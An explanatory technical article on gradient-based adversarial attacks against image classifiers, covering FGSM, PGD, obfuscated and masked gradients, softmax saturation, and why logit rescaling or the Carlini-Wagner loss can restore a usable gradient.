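# Obfuscated gradients and the Carlini-Wagner loss: why gradient-based attacks can fail on models trained without loss minimisation

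## How gradient-based attacks work and what they need from a classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed by a small, bounded amount so that a classifier gets it wrong. For example, a change to a photograph that is too faint for a person to notice can make the classifier switch from the right label to a wrong one, often with high confidence. A gradient-based attack searches for such a change efficiently by using the classifier's derivatives. It takes the loss, a number that measures how badly the classifier is doing on an input, computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel, and changes the pixels to increase it.

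A gradient-based attack can fail because the classifier is robust, so that no adversarial example exists within the permitted change, or because adversarial examples exist but the attack misses them. The attack can miss them when the gradient it follows is missing, wrong, noisy or vanishingly small. If the defence's design causes this gradient problem, the defence has obfuscated gradients, a term from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). A common fix is to give the attack a different loss, such as the Carlini-Wagner loss, which compares two raw class scores instead of using probabilities, but whether this works depends on where the gradient fails.

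### What the attacker may do and know

Robustness results mean little without a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one nobody could falsify the defence's claims. The attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack).

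The attacker's capability is usually defined as a limit on the distance between the original input and the altered one. For images, this distance is commonly measured with the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single number in the input. Digital images typically store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of $\varepsilon = 8/255$ lets the attacker raise or lower every colour value in the image at once by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, so the permitted inputs fill a box in 3,072 dimensions, centred on the original. Papers also write this limit as $\varepsilon = 8$ when pixel values run from 0 to 255, and as 0.031 when they run from 0 to 1.

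This is a crude stand-in for "looks the same to a person". Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, point out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is invisible to people but very large in such a norm. Carlini and colleagues concede that this threat model matches real threats poorly, but argue that a classifier that fails under tiny bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too.

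A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence. If the defence draws random numbers when it runs, the attacker knows their distribution but not the particular draw. A black-box attacker sees only outputs, or makes adversarial examples on another model and hopes they carry over. To estimate a gradient from outputs alone, an attacker can change one input value at a time by a small amount and measure the loss. For a colour image of 200 by 200 pixels, Mucsányi and colleagues count 120,001 queries for a single gradient. The white-box attacker gets the same gradient from one forward and one backward pass, provided the backward pass works.

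### From class scores to a loss

A classifier for $K$ classes ends in $K$ raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the logits, and its answer is the class with the largest. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class $y$:

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

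The cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. It is close to zero when the model is confident and right, and it grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero. Ordinary training changes the weights to lower this loss, while the standard attack changes the input to raise it.

An untargeted attack aims for a negative margin, where the margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. Cross-entropy is a substitute for that goal. With two classes, $L = \log(1 + e^{-m})$ for a margin $m$, so raising the loss always lowers the margin. With more classes, the loss can rise without the margin falling, because several unlikely classes can gain a little probability while the closest rival loses some.

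### One signed step, then many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

The attack uses the sign of the gradient because the box limits the change to each pixel value separately. Close to $x$, the loss changes by roughly $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient for pixel value $i$ and $\delta_i$ is the change to it. If no $\delta_i$ may exceed $\varepsilon$ in size, this sum is largest when each $\delta_i$ is $\varepsilon$ times the sign of $g_i$, however small $g_i$ is. The loss then increases by about $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$.

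That sum explains why small changes to the inputs can have a large effect on the output. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and an average weight of size $m$, the output shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even if the change to each one stays the same. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and a limit of 8/255, the shift is nearly 1. Random noise of the same size shifts the output far less because its effects tend to cancel, so the attacker needs the gradient to choose changes whose effects add up. For logistic regression, a linear two-class model, FGSM finds the most damaging change in the box exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% after FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on a scale from 0 to 1.

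Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against this. The original image and its FGSM version lie in different linear pieces of the network, and the path towards the FGSM version crosses more of these pieces than a random path does. A gradient taken at the start can therefore become inaccurate well before the end of a full-length step.

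Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by taking smaller steps and computing the gradient afresh at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ projects the result back into the permitted box. In the $\ell_\infty$ case, this means clipping each pixel's change to at most $\varepsilon$ in either direction. The attack usually starts at a random point in the box, and careful evaluators repeat it from several. FGSM is the special case with one step of size $\alpha = \varepsilon$, starting from the original image. The method has hardly changed since. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used 20 steps of size $\varepsilon/4$ with three random starts,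 and scored each image by the worst of the three results. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still classifies correctly under such an attack.

Attacks with many steps still use the sign of the gradient partly for convenience. With signed steps, $\alpha$ is simply a number of pixel levels, which is the reason Mądry and colleagues give. Raw input gradients also tend to be very small. The tutorial *Gradient Attacks*, by the security group AI Village, first adds the raw gradient to some images, which works badly, and then switches to a normalised step. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had to search step sizes beyond 30,000 for raw gradients, while the largest they tried for signed gradients was $2\varepsilon$.

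Yang and colleagues also measured the effect of using only the gradient's sign. Against a network trained on adversarial examples, seven signed steps reduced accuracy to 43.19% and seven raw steps to 44.54%. The signed attack pushed 86.9% of pixel values to the edge of the box, compared with 59.1% for the raw attack. The sign therefore helps but is hardly necessary. After a single step, the raw attack had reduced accuracy further than the signed one (58.74% against 65.51%), though it started from the clean image and the signed attack from a random point. A variant that accumulates raw gradients without clipping the running total reduced accuracy to 42.88%, slightly below both seven-step results. Mucsányi and colleagues regard the choice between signed and raw gradients as mostly a matter of experience.

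Taking the sign of the gradient discards its magnitude, so a gradient ten billion times too small produces exactly the same step as one of normal size. The optimisation notes *Part 4 general steepest descent* list this ability to move through flat regions as an advantage of normalised steps. But the sign of zero is zero, so a pixel whose gradient is exactly zero does not change. If the gradient is mostly noise, the attack still takes full-length steps, in directions that have little to do with the loss.

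### A worked example

Take an image of four pixels, $x = (0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6)$, and two classes, A and B, of which A is correct. Let the logits be

$$z_A = 2x_1 - x_2 + x_3, \qquad z_B = -x_1 + x_2 + x_4.$$

On this image $z_A = 1.0$ and $z_B = 0.5$. The margin is 0.5, the probability of A is 0.622, and the cross-entropy loss is 0.474.

The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to each logit is that class's probability, minus 1 for the true class. Here that gives $-0.378$ for A and $+0.378$ for B. Multiplying each by the weights of its class and adding up gives the input gradient:

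$$\nabla_x L = 0.378 \times (-3, 2, -1, 1) = (-1.13, 0.76, -0.38, 0.38).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, FGSM subtracts 0.1 from the first and third pixels and adds 0.1 to the others. The new image is $(0.5, 0.6, 0.2, 0.7)$, with $z_A = 0.6$ and $z_B = 0.8$. The margin is now $-0.2$, the loss is 0.798, and the classifier outputs B. A raw gradient step, scaled so that its largest pixel change is also 0.1, would leave the two classes tied, because it barely changes the third and fourth pixels.

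Because the model is linear, we can also calculate when no attack can work. Each unit of $\varepsilon$ can lower the margin by at most $3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7$. At $\varepsilon = 0.07$ the largest possible drop is 0.49, so the margin stays at 0.01 or above and the classifier is robust on this image to every attack within that limit.

### The input gradient and the parameter gradient

The weights in this example came from no training at all, and the attack worked anyway. A loss depends on both the weights $\theta$ and the input $x$, and so it has two gradients. The parameter gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ tells a training algorithm how to change the weights while the data stay fixed. The input gradient $\nabla_x L$ tells an attacker how to change the data while the weights stay fixed. Mądry and colleagues put both into one formula for training a robust model:

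$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right].$$

The attacker works on the inner maximum, using input gradients. The trainer works on the outer minimum, using parameter gradients.

In the four-pixel model, the parameter gradient and the input gradient are both computed from the pair $(-0.378, 0.378)$. Multiplying the pair by the pixel values gives the parameter gradient, and multiplying it by the weights gives the input gradient. Someone who found the weights by trial and error, or copied them from a table, would never compute the parameter gradient. The input gradient would still exist, because it requires only a differentiable path from input to loss. Isolated kinks, like the one at zero in the common ReLU unit (which outputs the larger of its input and zero), do little harm in practice. A unit that jumps between 0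 and 1 is a more serious problem, because its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump.

It also follows that the attacker can choose the attack's loss, which need not be the loss used to train the network.

### What "trained without loss minimisation" covers

"Trained without loss minimisation" loosely covers three situations that affect an attack differently. First, some networks learn by minimising a loss other than cross-entropy, such as the squared difference between the outputs and a target. Their training does minimise a loss, but that loss does not encourage the logits to behave well under softmax, which the standard attack applies to them. Second, some networks learn by rules that follow no loss gradient, such as strengthening a connection according to the activity at its two ends. Third, a network trained by such rules may also contain units with no useful derivative, since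 its training did not require one.

Other classifiers place an untrained preprocessor in front of a network that was trained in the ordinary way. The preprocessor may compress the image, reduce its number of colours, or crop and resize it at random, and is meant to destroy the attacker's changes before they reach the network. Athalye and colleagues write many such classifiers as $f(g(x))$, where $f$ is the trained network and $g$ is a preprocessor whose output stays close to its input.

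In all of these cases the evaluator is using an attack outside the setting it was built for. Carlini and colleagues warn that the usual attacks "were designed to be effective on standard neural networks", and that any change to the architecture or training process is likely to affect how well they perform.

### The gradient as three factors

Write $u = g(x)$ for what the preprocessor hands to the network and $z = f(u)$ for the logits. The chain rule of calculus then splits the input gradient of the defended classifier into a product:

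$$\nabla_x L = J_g(x)^\top \; J_f(u)^\top \; \nabla_z L.$$

The backward pass works through it from right to left, starting with $\nabla_z L$, which holds the derivative of the loss with respect to each class's logit. It then uses $J_f(u)$, which holds the derivatives of every logit with respect to every value entering the network, and finally $J_g(x)$, which holds the derivatives of the preprocessor's output with respect to the raw input. Without a preprocessor, $J_g$ is the identity and can be omitted.

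Changing the loss changes only $\nabla_z L$. In the four-pixel example, that factor was the pair $(-0.378, 0.378)$, and the weights made up $J_f$. Under cross-entropy, the size of the pair depends on how confident the model is. Multiplying all logits by the same positive constant can change that confidence, but it keeps the logits in the same order and so leaves every decision unchanged. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, multiplied the logits of one trained network by constants from a thousandth to a thousand, and its accuracy under PGD changed markedly. A different loss can address this problem because the problem is in the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. If the problem is in $J_f$ or $J_g$, the product will still contain the faulty factor whatever loss the attacker chooses.

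Suppose a defender puts a rounding step in front of the four-pixel model, so that $g$ rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth. Rounding changes neither the original image nor the adversarial one, and with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the model still answers B for the adversarial one. But rounding is flat between its jumps, so its derivative at $x$ is zero. This makes the whole product zero, and PGD from the original image never moves. From a random start, PGD would stay where it began, and about one start in fifty gives a wrong answer.

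### What a failed attack establishes

The true robust accuracy of a classifier is the share of inputs on which no permitted change causes an error. An attack tries only some of those changes. If it finds an error, anyone can confirm it by running the classifier on the changed input, but if it finds none, a better search might still find one. The accuracy measured under attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Athalye and colleagues describe the resulting asymmetry between an attacker, who needs only one attack that works, and a defender, who has to show that none does.

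The bound can be loose even when nothing is wrong with the gradient. Mądry and colleagues tested one adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, at $\varepsilon = 8$ on the 0-to-255 scale. Every row below uses the same weights.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

When Madry et al. ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This gave them some reason to think that further searching would gain little, and they conjectured that a network robust to PGD is robust to every attack that relies only on gradients. The evidence is good for the networks they examined, which were all trained by minimising cross-entropy through differentiable layers, but it is weaker for a classifier whose gradients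 behave differently.

Running several different attacks and keeping the worst result tightens the bound. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, is a popular way to do this, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it for that reason. Two of the four are versions of PGD, and one, Square Attack, uses no gradients. The other approach is to study the particular defence and build an attack for it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) does this for thirteen defences, in most cases starting by constructing a loss on which gradient descent could succeed.

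Robust accuracy alone does not show whether an attack failed because no adversarial example exists or because the attack missed one. *Defeating Zero Gradients*, a tutorial for the software library SecML-Torch, reports a robust accuracy of 1.00 under PGD, then checks whether the steps were too short or the gradient was zero. PGD also fails on the four-pixel model in two settings. At $\varepsilon = 0.07$ without rounding, there is no adversarial example to find. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ with rounding, PGD started from the original image misses an adversarial example at the corner of the box.

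## Gradient masking and the three kinds of obfuscated gradient

The term "gradient masking" is older than "obfuscated gradients" and covers more. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues used it in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Their example was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training example. It has no gradient for an attacker to follow, but small changes to the input can still fool it.

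Papernot and colleagues also showed how to get around such a defence. The attacker collects the target model's labels for some inputs, trains a second network (a substitute) to give the same labels, and makes adversarial examples using the substitute's gradients. Many of these also fool the target. In one experiment on handwritten digits, they trained a network on FGSM examples with $\varepsilon = 0.15$ and attacked it with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. FGSM succeeded 10.1% of the time using the network's own gradients and 38.5% of the time using the substitute's. The attack that required full access to the network did worse than the one that required only its labels, so the network's gradients were a poor guide to its weaknesses.

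*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) defines gradient masking broadly, to include any defence that makes the gradient useless to an attacker, even if the defender does so unknowingly. Athalye and colleagues reserved the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design necessarily masks the gradient, as distinct from networks that come to mask it during training.

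### Shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients

A shattered gradient is missing or incorrect. The cause may be an operation without a useful derivative, or numerical instability. Goodfellow's example is a staircase,

$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil cx \rceil}{c},$$

which rounds $x$ up to the next of $c$ levels per unit. With $c = 255$, a classifier behind this function works almost as before, but the slope between jumps is zero, as with the rounding step in the four-pixel example. Replacing the jumps with steep ramps makes the function continuous and hardly helps. If each ramp takes up a fifth of a step, the slope is 0 at four points out of five and 5 at the rest, and narrower ramps make a non-zero slope as rare as one likes.

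Athalye and colleagues also count smooth operations whose gradient points an attack in the wrong direction. For example, $h(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01. But its slope, $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, is negative at about 47% of points, and an attack that follows the slope at those points moves the wrong way.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that draw random numbers when they run. Suppose the loss for one pixel is $\ell(u) = u + \tfrac{1}{2}\sin(2\pi u)$, and the defence adds a random shift $s$, uniform between 0 and 1, to the pixel's value $x$ before computing the loss. Averaged over all shifts, the slope is 1, so the attacker should increase $x$. For a single shift, the slope is $1 + \pi\cos(2\pi(x+s))$, which ranges from $-2.1$ to $4.1$ and is negative about 40% of the time. Averaging ten draws reduces the chance of a wrong sign to about 8%. Expectation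 over transformation (EOT) is based on this averaging.

Vanishing and exploding gradients often come from defences that run a computation many times, feeding each output back in as the next input. The chain rule then multiplies one derivative per round. Consider the map

$$x_{k+1} = 3x_k^2 - 2x_k^3.$$

It pushes values below 0.5 towards 0 and values above 0.5 towards 1. After ten rounds, an input of 0.4 ends up almost exactly at 0 and an input of 0.6 almost exactly at 1, so the output depends heavily on the input. But the slope is only about $2 \times 10^{-32}$ at 0.4, compared with about 58 at 0.5. PGD could still use the tiny slope, because it uses only the gradient's sign. One more round shrinks the slope at 0.4 to about $10^{-66}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero.

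In the chain rule, each of these toy functions makes $J_g$ unreliable when it acts as a preprocessor and $J_f$ unreliable when it is a layer inside the network. A random shift also changes the value $u$ that the network receives, so the attack evaluates $J_f$ and $\nabla_z L$ at a different point on each draw.

### The 2018 survey and adversarial training

Athalye and colleagues applied their classification to the nine defences at the machine learning conference ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these fully and one partly.

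Researchers already knew that gradient masking was a weak defence. In their conference talk, Athalye and colleagues argued that obfuscated gradients were not simply gradient masking, because if they were, seven of nine defences would not have relied on them. This argument concerns the state of the field more than the mechanism, but it does support a separate name, since people who knew that masking was weak had evidently failed to recognise it in their own designs.

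Both of the remaining papers used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues trained their network on PGD examples, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 0.031$. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the paper's claims and found no sign of masking. Their gradient attacks succeeded on many images, as expected if the gradient was useful and the network was only partly robust. Mądry and colleagues had also run the standard checks for a broken gradient.

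Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, describes real robustness as moving the decision boundary further from the data, and masking as leaving the boundary close but turning the gradient away from it. The figures below are from his tests on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255 in every attack.

| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.5% | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
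| On PGD examples, $\varepsilon = 8/255$ | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% |
| On FGSM examples, $\varepsilon = 16/255$ | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5% | 76.0% | 73.5% | 39.0% |

The network trained on PGD examples loses accuracy gradually as the attacks get stronger. The one trained on FGSM examples is more accurate under FGSM than on clean images, but fails completely against PGD. With Adversarial Interpolation, a published training method, PGD overstates the network's robustness by 34.5 points, but the network still keeps 39% accuracy under AutoAttack. Gomes therefore treats masking as a matter of degree, which seems right, since a network can be masked and still be somewhat robust.

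Adversarial training has improved considerably since 2018, though CIFAR-10 remains unsolved. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that a large network trained on 300 million synthetic images reached about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) reviewed the 98 CIFAR-10 models listed for this limit on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack. Their mean robust accuracy was 53.44% and the best was 75.28%. None was newer than 2024, so the list's record had not changed in 2025 or the first half of 2026. Robust training also reduced the models' clean accuracy, which averaged 12 points below that of the best ordinary classifier.

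Bartoldson and colleagues expect larger models and more data to bring only slow progress. Their scaling laws predict that accuracy on attacked images will level off near 90%, and they estimate that matching people would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. People also score only about 90% on these images, because the attack sometimes changes a picture so much that its original label no longer fits.

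### Masking that a network learns

Adversarial training can cause gradient masking if the attack used in training is too weak. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explains how this happens with single-step attacks such as FGSM. Training lowers the loss on the examples that the single step produces. It can do this either by removing the adversarial examples near each image or by bending the loss surface so sharply around the image that a single gradient step produces a harmless input. Both solutions minimise the training loss, but only the first makes the network robust. Tramèr and colleagues compare the second to reward hacking, where a system meets its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

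They found this in a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The average cosine similarity between the directions of a single-step and a multi-step attack was 0.13 on the ordinary network and 0.02 on the adversarially trained one (1 would mean identical directions). Adversarial training had made the gradient a poor guide to where the loss was high, but had not made it vanish. Its average size was 0.17, against 0.10 on the ordinary network. Single-step examples made on the adversarially trained network itself caused errors on 26.6% of images, and examples made on a different network caused errors on 36.3%.

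Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the change as it happened by training a small network on FGSM examples and saving its weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. After the collapse, accuracy under a weaker three-step PGD rose to 86%. Pan's remedy adds terms to the loss that keep the outputs on clean and attacked images close together, and resets the weights to their running average when robustness drops. It prevented the collapse in every run and reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

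Athalye and colleagues don't count such cases as "obfuscated gradients" because nothing in the architecture forces the masking. The same network has a usable gradient when its weights come from PGD training, whereas a staircase function in front of the network masks the gradient whatever the weights are.

### Badly run attacks

An attack can also fail when the gradient is good. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found that the PGD code in the four most widely used Python attack libraries returned the last point of the search even when an earlier point had already fooled the classifier. Other evaluators stopped the attack too early, after 7 or 10 steps. Evaluators can fix these failures by correcting the code or running the attack longer.

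Pintor and colleagues put shattered and stochastic gradients in a separate group of failures, which depend on both the model and the attacker's choice of loss. This grouping is useful because the same network can have a useless gradient under one loss and a good one under another. However, the groups can overlap. Some evaluators removed a non-differentiable preprocessor, attacked the remaining network, and found that their examples failed against the full defence. Their attack was poor, but they used it because the preprocessor had shattered the gradient.

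### Hard cases

Under Athalye and colleagues' definition, a defence can have obfuscated gradients even if its designer did not mean to mask them, provided that the masking follows from the design. Masking can also arise in quantised networks, which store their numbers with few bits to save memory and computation. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) points out that the rounding can make a heavily quantised model appear to resist gradient attacks, although its engineers only wanted efficiency. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020) reports that PGD could not reduce the accuracy of binary networks, an extreme form of quantised network, to zero with any step size, while modified attacks could. The gradient is equally useless to an attacker and needs the same repairs, even if one objects that such a network is not a defence and so falls outside the definition.

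The leaderboard's top model is harder to classify. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) takes the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, freezes its weights, and inserts a thresholding step before each activation function. The step replaces any value close to its average with the average, so its derivative there is zero. Robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 75.28%. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the step masks the gradient, but they also measured gains under black-box attacks, and an attack adapted to the step removed only a little of the improvement. The step therefore obfuscates the gradient by design, but some of the added robustness is probably real. Amini and colleagues ran the adaptive test on their own defence, so 73.71% is the safer figure for what adversarial training achieves by itself. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the network without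 the added step as first on CIFAR-10.

Some masking fits none of the three kinds. Label smoothing trains a network towards less certain targets, such as 90% for the right class instead of 100%. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) found that combining label smoothing with adversarial training can mask gradients and inflate measured robustness, although the method involves no rounding, randomness or long chain of computation.

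A softmax saturates when the true class's logit is far above the others. The gradient of cross-entropy then becomes tiny and may round to zero. Goodfellow treats this as gradient masking, whether or not anyone intended it. "Obfuscated" is also a fair description when the training method causes the saturation, as in defensive distillation, which trains a network on softened probabilities from another network. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) lists defensive distillation among the techniques that make the gradient vanish numerically. If a network merely happens to end up with large logits, "masked" is more accurate, although Athalye and colleagues count unintended numerical instability as a cause of shattered gradients.

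Saturation makes $\nabla_z L$ vanish but can leave $J_f$ and $J_g$ intact. CLEVER, a method that estimates robustness from sampled gradients, avoids the problem by using the logits directly, and an attack can do the same.

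## Why cross-entropy can leave an attack without a usable gradient

To see how much the gradient shrinks when the softmax saturates, differentiate the cross-entropy loss, $L = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, with respect to one logit, $z_i$. The first term contributes $-1$ for the true class and nothing for the others. The second contributes $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is the probability $p_i$. The gradient with respect to the logits is therefore

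$$\nabla_z L = p - \mathbf{1}_y,$$

where $\mathbf{1}_y$ is the one-hot label, a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. If the network gives the true class a probability near 1, every entry is near zero.

With two classes, $p_y = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ at margin $m$, and the two entries are equal and opposite. Their size is

$$1 - p_y = \frac{1}{1+e^m}.$$

This gives 0.378 at the margin of 0.5 in the four-pixel example, as before. At large margins, each extra unit of margin divides the gradient by about 2.7.

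| Margin | Size of the gradient | Raw step | Signed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | small | full length |
| 20 | $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ | practically none | full length |
| 110 | $1.7 \times 10^{-48}$, which rounds to 0 | none | none |

Having more classes changes little. With ten classes, the gradient for the true class is at most about nine times as large at the same margin, which has the same effect as lowering the margin by 2.2.

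The last row depends on the limits of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which neural networks usually use. The smallest positive number it stores at full precision is about $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$. Smaller numbers lose digits, down to a minimum of $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, and anything much below that underflows to zero. The two-class gradient falls below the first of these limits at a margin of about 87 and is always zero above about 104. Between those margins, whether it becomes zero depends on whether the hardware keeps the low-precision numbers or replaces them with zero.

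### Signed and raw steps

PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it can still change the image at a margin of 20. At a margin of 110, no pixel changes, and repeating the step doesn't help because the next gradient is computed from the same image.

An attack that adds the raw gradient already stalls at a margin of 20. If the weights are around 1 and the step size is 1, the attack tries to change a pixel by about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. But 32-bit numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so adding this amount to a pixel value of 0.6 gives 0.6 again. To move the pixel by one level (1/255), the attacker would need a step size of about two million. If the margin then fell to 5, the gradient would be three million times larger, and the same step size would be far too large.

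Rounding also somewhat weakens the signed attack. Above a margin of about 17, $p_y$ is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic stores it as exactly 1. Software that computes the true class's entry as $p_y - 1$ then gets zero, while the rival's tiny probability stays nonzero. The attack's steps are still chosen to raise the rival's logit, but no longer to lower the true class's.

The four-pixel model shows both effects. Multiplying its logits by 40 raises the margin from 0.5 to 20. The computed gradient then depends only on the weights of class B, and the third pixel has no weight in B, so FGSM does not change that pixel and produces the image $(0.5, 0.6, 0.3, 0.7)$. On the original scale, this image's logits are 0.7 for A and 0.8 for B, so the attack still succeeds, but B's lead is half what it was before. Multiplying by 220 instead raises the margin to 110, and PGD never moves from the original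 image. This model still classifies the adversarial image from the earlier example as B.

A random start can help, but only if it lands at a point where the margin is small enough.

A targeted attack, by contrast, starts with a strong gradient and loses it after it succeeds. It lowers $-\log p_t$ for a chosen class $t$, and the gradient with respect to the logits is $p - \mathbf{1}_t$. When the network is confident in the true class, the entries for the true and target classes are close to 1 and $-1$. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) saw the gradient fade in *Logit Margin Matters*, where they made examples on one ImageNet network to fool another and wanted the target class to lead by as much as possible. Under cross-entropy, the lead grew for a few iterations and then stopped. Dividing the logits by 5 or 20 before the softmax kept it growing for longer.

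### Rescaling the logits

Multiplying every logit by a positive constant $c$ changes no decision, so the adversarial examples stay the same too. For two classes, though, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the original logits becomes

$$\frac{c}{1 + e^{cm}}.$$

The constant $c$ in the numerator enlarges the gradient, but as $c$ grows, the exponential in the denominator soon outweighs it. A large enough $c$ therefore makes the attack fail without making the classifier more robust, and the attack works again if the logits are divided by $c$.

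Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, tried dividing the logits by a million on a CIFAR-10 network that Pang and colleagues had trained with their own loss. Before the division, PGD on cross-entropy with a perturbation limit of $\varepsilon = 8/255$ left 90.2% accuracy at both step sizes tested. After it, accuracy fell to 12.9% with steps of $\varepsilon/10$ and to 2.5% with steps of $\varepsilon/2$. Croce and Hein's own attack, FAB, reduced accuracy to 0.3% without rescaling. FAB estimates the distance to the decision boundary by dividing a difference of logits by the size of its gradient, so any constant multiplying the logits cancels out.

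Croce and Hein (2020) repeated the test at several scales in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, which introduced AutoAttack. They divided the logits of a CIFAR-10 network from *Controlling Neural Level Sets* (Atzmon, Haim and colleagues, 2019) by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. At each scale they ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 images with $\varepsilon = 0.031$ and counted how many entries of the input gradient were exactly zero. At the original scale almost all of them were zero, and PGD greatly overestimated the network's robustness. Dividing the logits alone restored the gradient and gave a much more accurate estimate.

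On the full test set, without rescaling, this network classified 81.30% of clean images correctly and 78.94% under cross-entropy attacks. Croce and Hein got exactly the same accuracy under attack from all seven versions they tried, which differed in step size and in whether they used momentum. This is expected if most images had no gradient to follow, because changing the step size has no effect when the attack cannot take a step.

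Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) separate the effect of logit scale from that of the choice of loss in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*. They attacked the same network with 100 steps of PGD.

| Loss | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 79.12% |
| Cross-entropy on logits divided by the gap between the top two | 40.15% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 40.07% |

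The first two rows use the same loss function. Dividing the logits by the gap between the top two keeps those two 1 apart at every step, so the softmax cannot saturate. This alone halves the measured robustness, and the Carlini-Wagner loss barely lowers it further. GAMA-PGD, another attack in the comparison, builds its loss from the difference between two softmax probabilities and left measured robustness at 79.69%, so removing the logarithm does not help if the softmax stays.

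Yu and colleagues also derive the best scale. For two classes, their formula amounts to choosing the $c$ that maximises $c/(1+e^{cm})$, which happens when the rescaled margin is about 1.28. Recomputing the best scale at each step left the model with 40.12% accuracy, almost the same as with the simpler rule.

Yu and colleagues tested fourteen other CIFAR-10 networks with the same kind of perturbation. On these networks, cross-entropy and the Carlini-Wagner loss differed by less than 3 points, and cross-entropy was sometimes stronger. Yu and colleagues attribute these smaller gaps to floating-point error as well, because their rescaled loss beat plain cross-entropy on all fourteen. This explanation is less convincing for the smaller gaps, because rescaling also changes how much weight cross-entropy gives to each competing class, and would do so even in exact arithmetic.

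### Why the training loss matters

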